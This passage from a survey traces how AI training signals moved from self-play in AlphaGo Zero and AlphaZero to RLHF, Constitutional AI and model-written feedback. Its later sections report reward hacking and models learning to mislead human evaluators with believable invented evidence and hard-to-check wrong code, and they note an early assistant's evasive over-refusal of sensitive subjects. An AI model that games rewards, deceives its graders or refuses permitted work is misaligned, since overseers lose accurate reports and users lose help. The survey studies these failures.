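plus a small penalty on large parameters. The value v is the network's prediction and z is the actual result, 1 or −1. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the search's. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second is the loss used for image labels, with the search's probabilities in place of a single correct answer. In the example it is −(0.25 ln 0.7 + 0.75 ln 0.3) = 0.99, and it falls to its minimum of 0.56 when the network's probabilities match the search's.

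The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Training teaches the network to find in one step some of what previously took 1,600 simulations, so the next search starts from a better guess.

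The search's probabilities are labels that the program makes for itself, like Noisy Student's pseudo-labels. Nothing in Noisy Student's procedure could expose a consistent mistake, but in Go the result of the game can. If the network overrates a type of position, the program steers toward it, loses, and learns to give it a lower value. However, the winner of a game might not have won if both sides had played perfectly, and a mistake that neither side ever exploits can survive. The team therefore varied the games by adding random noise to the move probabilities. For the first 30 moves, the program also chose each move with probability proportional to how often the search had tried it, instead of always taking the top move.

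Checking progress also required no people. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent of them.

### Match results and the comparison with human training

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, it beat that version, which had trained for several months, 100–0 under the time limits of the original match. A larger AlphaGo Zero network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

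AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the 100–0 score does not measure the effect of removing human games. Silver and colleagues found that switching to the ResNet design, which came from image recognition, and merging the move and value networks into one each added about 600 Elo points. The final AlphaGo Zero was only 1,446 points ahead of the version that beat Lee. Master is a closer comparison because it used the same design and learning algorithm. But it both started from human games and used hand-written descriptions of the board, so the 89–11 score does not show how much each affected the result.

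For a more direct test, the team trained an identical network to imitate moves from human games. It played better at first, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training. On a separate collection of professional games, the imitation network predicted 54.3 percent of the moves correctly, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-play network after three days. The self-play network was better at predicting who won those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the imitation network.

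A score like ImageNet's, based on agreement with human labels, would have ranked the weaker Go player first. The researchers knew it was weaker because they could count wins, which did not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. But this network was trained only to imitate human moves, so its defeat shows that imitation alone is inferior, but does not show that starting from human games does lasting harm.

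Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was familiar to Go players. It learned to play standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Chess was a harder test of the general idea because decades of expert work had already produced programs far stronger than any person. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Because both games allow draws, their program, AlphaZero, predicted an expected result between −1 and 1, with a draw counted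 as 0. The team trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go with nearly the same settings, and updated each network continuously instead of holding contests between versions.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games |
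| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | won 61% of games |

In an earlier paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, with a fixed time of one minute per move. The later match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a library of prepared openings.

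AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, because its network directed the search to fewer, more promising lines. Its short training times understate the computation involved. The team generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, so the nine hours of chess training would have taken one chip about five years. The Go training would have taken one chip nearly 180 years.

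AlphaZero also won at Go with less built-in knowledge than AlphaGo Zero had. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the game, and AlphaGo Zero used this fact to get eight training positions from each one, but AlphaZero did not. Both programs had made 700,000 updates, but AlphaZero used twice as many positions in each, so more computation may partly have made up for the missing knowledge.

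### "The Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) extends this pattern to AI research in general. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". His reason is the falling price of computing. Adding human knowledge improves a program for a while, and it looks like the best approach because the available computing power seems fixed over the few years of a research project. Over a longer period, computation becomes vastly cheaper, and a program designed around human ideas is often badly suited to using it.

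Sutton gives four examples. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go programs succeeded in a similar way 20 years later, using learning from self-play as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in general methods for making discoveries, mainly search and learning, rather than what people have already discovered.

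The examples support Sutton's claim about hand-written strategies and features, but not all of them show that programs can do without human data. AlexNet used no hand-designed features but still needed more than a million human labels. AlphaGo Zero used neither hand-designed features nor human examples. Both programs still needed a definition of a right answer, which came from the labellers for AlexNet and from the rules of Go for AlphaGo Zero. The essay does not separate these kinds of human input, so it gives little help in deciding which of them more computation can replace. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's account of the past and asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for that account to keep holding.

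Some of the people behind these ideas have since founded companies to apply them more widely. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, co-founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company valued at $5 billion that aims to build superintelligence with the methods used for games. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

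### Why the rules of Go could replace human judgment

DeepMind listed the knowledge it had built into AlphaGo Zero. The program had the exact rules, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves, and an exact method of scoring a finished game. DeepMind had to choose which scoring rules to use, because the ones people use do not give a well-defined score if a game stops before territory boundaries are settled, which happens often when a beginner program plays at random. The team trained the program with Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version that a computer can apply to any final position, and used ordinary Chinese rules for the matches.

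Once they had made that choice, every game produced a correct result without extra work. The researchers could discard human opinions about good moves because those opinions were only a guide to winning, and a program could check for a win directly. Self-play also gave the network an opponent of its own strength at every stage. Silver and colleagues describe the method as most directly applicable to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. *AlphaZero* (2018), DeepMind's account for general readers, adds that AI systems that master one skill often fail when the task changes slightly.

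Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as predicting how proteins fold. DeepMind largely solved that problem in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, but the program learned from experimentally determined protein structures, which served as labels. DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's methods to formal mathematics, which is closer to Go because a program can check a proof exactly. AlphaProof was an early case of the verifiable rewards later used to train language models.

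Most tasks lack one or more of these properties. Trials can show whether a new drug helps patients, but they take years, so a program cannot try millions of candidates. No rule can score a translation or a piece of advice the way a game's rules score a final position. Programs can compute substitutes, such as a summary's word overlap with a human-written one, but a policy trained to maximise that score could raise it by copying the right words without writing better summaries.

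## Reward models learned from human preferences (2017–2022)

When no program can score a model's outputs, people can judge them, but they are far too slow to judge them all. At four seconds per game, one person would need more than 5,400 hours to score the 4.9 million games from AlphaGo Zero's first three days. From 2017 on, researchers reduced this work by having people judge a small sample of outputs and training a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then scored everything else. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turned text predictors like GPT-2 into assistants that follow instructions. But a reward model only approximates what people want, which gave policies new errors to exploit.

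### From comparisons to scores

People are bad at giving consistent numerical scores, since one reader's 7 out of 10 is another's 5. Saying which of two outputs is better is easier, so reward models usually learn from comparisons. The label is the person's choice. To turn choices into scores, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers A is

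P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With scores of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so the first output should win 73 percent of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Elo ratings work the same way on a different scale, where one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

The reward model is a neural network that takes an output and returns one number, its score. It trains with the same loss as an image classifier, applied to the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first output and 1.31 if they chose the second. The update widens the gap between the two scores in the first case and narrows it in the second.

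The gap therefore reflects how often people choose one output over the other, which can differ from how much better it is. Suppose one of two answers reads more smoothly but contains a serious factual error that only three labellers in ten notice. If the other seven choose it, the loss is lowest when the wrong answer scores 0.85 higher than the right one.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train policies on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot easily define or demonstrate it, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Their system ran three processes at once. The policy acted in a simulation and trained on the reward model's scores. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip, or marked the pair as equal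 or impossible to compare. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

The team first tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the real score. Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the same kind of training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

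Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The feedback covered less than 1 percent of the policy's interactions with the simulation. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 for computing.

The researchers then taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a scoring formula. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time.

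The team had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When it collected them only at the start, a policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. As a policy changes, it reaches situations that the early comparisons did not include, and the reward model's scores there may be badly wrong.

### Summaries that people preferred

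*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE, the usual word-overlap score for summaries, picked the same summary as human labellers about 57 percent of the time when both summaries came from models trained on human examples. For summaries from the paper's best models, the figure was about 50 percent, no better than chance.

A team at OpenAI collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on them. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters, trained against such a reward model, wrote summaries that people preferred to the post author's own 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries, so the result doesn't show that an hour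 spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them.

Some of the improvement came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about five points, which left a 6.7-billion-parameter policy at about 65 percent. The reward model was also biased toward length. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

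### The steps of RLHF

GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, had the same difficulty as its predecessor with knowing which continuation a user wanted. When asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn it into InstructGPT, in three steps:

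1. Collect demonstrations. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, about 13,000 in all, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Train the reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking four outputs gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so this is much faster than showing pairs one at a time.
3. Train the policy. The model from step 1 answered another 31,000 prompts, for which people supplied no labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

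The reward in step 3 includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that step 1 produced:

reward = r − β × ln(p / p₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the policy now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer with a score of 2 has become 100 times more likely, and β is 0.1, the reward is 2 − 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 1.54. The average of ln(p / p₀) over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to the ones on which the reward model trained.

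The policy that maximises this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀ × e^(r/β). If two answers start out equally likely and have scores of 2 and 1, the policy picks the first 73 percent of the time with β at 1, 88 percent of the time with β at 0.5, and almost always with β at 0.1. When the penalty is weak, the policy therefore nearly always gives the answer that labellers prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly.

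*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the starting model. It works because the formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward r, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss.

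### What InstructGPT learned, and from whom

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

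The two fine-tuning stages for the largest model used less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, so most of the model's abilities must have come from the original training on text. RLHF mainly made the model use those abilities when asked. It also lowered scores on some standard tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word training into step 3. People preferred the small model's answers to GPT-3's, but this doesn't show that the small model knew more.

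About 40 contractors supplied the judgments. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had selected them partly for their agreement with its researchers. They agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so a majority vote could not correct mistakes. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. But OpenAI had hired them through the same companies, so this result is weak evidence of how other people would have judged.

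The instructions given to labellers also mattered. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, which taught the reward model to score hedging highly even when the answer was clear.

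### Why more optimisation eventually makes outputs worse

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties. People liked the summaries more at first, but less with further optimisation, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

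Measuring this curve precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the ground truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimised policies against the smaller models. They could then compare each policy's score from the smaller model with its ground-truth score.

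For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the penalty's). The starting model's average score counts as zero. As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.5. The true score is 1 at a distance of 1 and peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. It is back to zero at 7.4, and at 10 it is −1.5, much worse than with no reinforcement learning at all. The smaller reward model's score goes on rising the whole way, so someone watching only that score would see no reason to stop.

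The same thing happens without further training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n outputs and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The true score follows d × (α − βd), which rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline. If the errors are independent of true quality, follow a normal distribution and vary as much as quality does, an output that scores two points higher is on average one point better, so quality keeps rising with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the policy's outputs become less like the comparison data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. The policy then writes answers longer than any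 in the data, where extra length no longer helps, and the scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies do this in other experiments.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, while training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons produced reward models hardly better than chance. The drift penalty made the policy stop earlier on the curve but did not raise the true score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. In the illustration above, a policy that travels a distance of 7.4 ends with the same true score it started with. If the team collected new comparisons halfway and trained a new reward model, the formula predicts a score of 2.6 instead, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. This fits Christiano and colleagues'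 experience with Pong, but Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

Later research has confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Neither removing the separate reward model nor correcting for length eliminated the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still starts from Gao and colleagues' curve and Bradley–Terry comparisons, but also analyzes mathematically how the amount of comparison data and the distance a policy moves act as separate limits. Developers now use language models for much of the work of comparing outputs, and automatic checks where a task allows them.

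### Policies that mislead the evaluators themselves

Gao and colleagues' experiment treated the labels as correct by definition, so it left out another source of error, which is that real people can label incorrectly. In one of Christiano and colleagues' early experiments, a simulated robot hand learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The reward model had predicted people's choices well enough, but people had mistaken the appearance of a grasp for a real one.

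Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether language models learn to fool people in this way. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

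In all three cases, people approved more outputs after RLHF, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong output, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
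| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more believable. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests that the student evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

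But the training setup was unusual in ways the paper did not mention. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the policy. For about 86 to 88 percent of the questions, the remaining text did not contain the answer. The reward models received no passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter for nearly every question.

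They then repeated one of the three cases, general chat preferences, using a newer language model and giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the other two cases, though they noted that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

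Wen and colleagues replied that the missing passages were deliberate, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. Their evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, so the study is good evidence that a policy can learn to persuade people when whoever supplies the reward can't check the facts. But it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the reward model enough information to recognise a correct answer. This may not be possible when the policy knows more than its graders, and researchers have proposed debate between models as one way to help graders find errors.

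## Feedback written by language models (2022–2026)

InstructGPT's reward model needed human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a developer who wanted different behaviour had to collect new rankings. In late 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had a language model make some of the comparisons instead, a method that became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). By 2023, policies trained on the choices of a model judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person) did about as well in human evaluations as policies trained on human choices. Because these tests used human opinion as the standard, they could not show whether a model judge is reliable on work that people judge badly.

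### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic had earlier used human feedback to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless. The assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects, because the workers who compared its answers had favored evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would explain its objections, so in *Constitutional AI* they replaced the human labels for harmfulness with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

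The first of two training stages produced better answers to imitate:

1. Take a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and give it a prompt meant to elicit a harmful answer. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app.
2. Ask the model to say what is harmful about its answer. It wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Ask it to rewrite the answer. The new version advised against hacking and mentioned the legal risk.
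4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision nearly always removed most of the harmful content. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answer without criticising it first.

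The second stage was RLHF with a language model in place of the human judge. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge model received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers used the probabilities that the judge assigned to A and B as the label. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used its scores to train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning.

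A probability gives the reward model more information than a bare choice does. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher than B. If the label records only that A won, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better. But when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 1, and at 0.99 the loss is lowest at a gap of 4.6. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses, so the team limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which caps this gap at 0.41.

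### Which labels remained human

The judge replaced people only for harmlessness. The reward model also learned from human comparisons of which answer was more helpful.

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to elicit harm, for the first stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | none |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | none | 182,831 |
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | none |

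Crowd workers compared the finished models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the comparison favored the models trained with AI feedback, because the workers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasive one. The other model had learned to be evasive from older human labels, collected when workers only had to consider harm. Part of the advantage therefore came from better instructions, which would have improved human labels too.

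The new reward model was also open to reward hacking. Policies that trained against it for too long became harsh or answered most of the hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They used existing pairs of outputs for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human choices between the outputs in each pair and another on the choices of a large language model, PaLM 2 Large. They then used each reward model to train copies of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and people judged the results. The baseline in the table is the small model before reinforcement learning.

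| How often people preferred the first model | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful answers | Helpful answers, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For the third task, people rated each answer separately and judged 88 percent harmless after AI feedback, 76 percent after human feedback and 64 percent for the baseline. For summaries, more than half of the advantage over the baseline came from their greater length, but this was equally true of AI and human feedback.

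AI and human labels did equally well, even though reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately. On summaries, they were right 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent for models trained on human labels. On helpful answers, the figures were 67.8 and 76.0 percent. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful it will be in training.

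PaLM 2 Large agreed with human choices between pairs of summaries 78.0 percent of the time, while human labellers agree with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time. This comparison makes the model look better than it was, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

A much weaker judge was still useful. Labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which was the same size as the policy, matched people's preferences only 62.7 percent of the time. Yet people preferred the policy trained on those labels to the baseline 68 percent of the time, or 59 percent after correcting for length. The reward model trained on the labels matched people's preferences 66.4 percent of the time, although on a different set of pairs. This would fit the pattern of Noisy Student, in which a student averages out its teacher's scattered mistakes.

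### Skipping the reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, which they called direct RLAIF. The judge rates each new output from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the average is 7.1, and a linear rescaling turns this into a reward of 0.36.

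With the small judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74 percent of the time. The figure was 60 percent against summaries from the policy trained through a reward model, or 56 percent after correcting for length. For helpful answers, the judge was an exact copy of the model that the policy started from, and people preferred the trained policy's answers to that model's 66 percent of the time. A model can improve by training on its own judgments if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them.

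The drawback is that the judge must run on every output during training, whereas in ordinary RLAIF a large judge labels the comparisons once and a small reward model trained on those labels scores the outputs.

### How often a model judge agrees with people

Model judges soon became a standard way to test chatbots as well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways to use one. The judge can choose between two answers or declare a tie, score a single answer, or grade an answer using a reference solution. Comparing pairs picks up smaller differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring answers singly requires fewer judgments, though the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

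The team wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 and a person agreed 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for two people. Choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would give 33 percent. When the researchers excluded ties, the figures were 85 and 81 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. People usually quote these higher figures, but they leave out about a third of the votes, including every case where GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

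Many of the comparisons were also easy, since the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions. Agreement was nearly 100 percent when the two models differed most in quality and about 70 percent when they were closest. In RLAIF, both answers usually come from the same policy, so a judge's labels are probably less reliable than the 85 percent suggests.

When people disagreed with GPT-4's judgment, the researchers showed them its explanation. These people then called the judgment reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34 percent. They may have noticed something they had missed, or a well-written argument may have persuaded them. The researchers did not establish which answers were better, so either is possible.

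### Models that write the tasks, the answers and the grades

A developer also needs tasks for the model to practise on. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write them. They began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, a program showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 wrote new ones, such as writing a letter from a pet to an owner who has become less affectionate. GPT-3 then wrote an answer for each task, along with an input if the task needed one. The program threw out tasks that were worded too much like earlier ones and added the rest to the pool. This produced 52,445 tasks with 82,439 examples.

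One of the researchers checked 200 examples. The task made sense in 92 percent, but the answer was acceptable in only 58 percent, and every part was right in only 54 percent. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The score measures word overlap with reference answers, and the original GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant text and did not stop when it should have. Much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like, which a model can also learn from wrong answers.

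In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model write the grades as well. They argued that superhuman systems will need "superhuman feedback", and that an ordinary reward model can't supply it because it learns from people and then stops improving. They first fine-tuned Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each round of training then had four steps:

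1. Write new prompts. In the main experiments, a separate, fixed model did this.
2. Have the model being trained write four answers to each prompt.
3. Have the same model score each answer from 0 to 5 on written criteria such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. Pair the best answer with the worst and train the model on these pairs with DPO.

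The improved model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round. GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9 percent of the time before the first round, 15.4 percent after it and 20.4 percent after the second. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts showed the same trend. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7 percent to 80.4 and then 81.7 percent.

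However, most of the model's skill at judging came from human data. Training on 1,630 judging examples whose scores matched human rankings had raised its agreement with people from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. Two rounds of self-training added only 3 points. The answers also more than doubled in length, which may have helped them win, and improved little in mathematics and reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge, and expected the gains to level off.

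*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this loop, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, the rewards are −0.51 and −0.92, so training strengthens the right answer. If the probabilities are reversed, it strengthens the wrong one. Like Noisy Student's procedure, such a loop can remove mistakes that the model makes occasionally but not those it makes most of the time.

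### Why AI feedback might scale

The simplest argument for model-written feedback is that it costs less. Lee and colleagues estimated that having GPT-4 compare two summaries, once in each order, cost about 6 cents at 2023 prices. Paying a person to read the same text cost about 67 cents. At those rates, labelling as many comparisons as Bai and colleagues' 182,831 would cost about $11,000 with a model and $122,000 with people.

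Model labels are also faster to replace than human labels. When a developer changes the goal of training, human labels collected for the old goal become much less useful, but a model can relabel everything under new instructions. Bai and colleagues gave this as one reason for developing their method. By 2025, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers were also using language models as judges to evaluate models and to score answers against rubrics.

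*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that human annotations can be inconsistent. A model judge can apply the same instructions to every pair without tiring. But as with ImageNet's voters, consistency doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. More labels bring the policy closer to the model's preferences, including any that people don't share.

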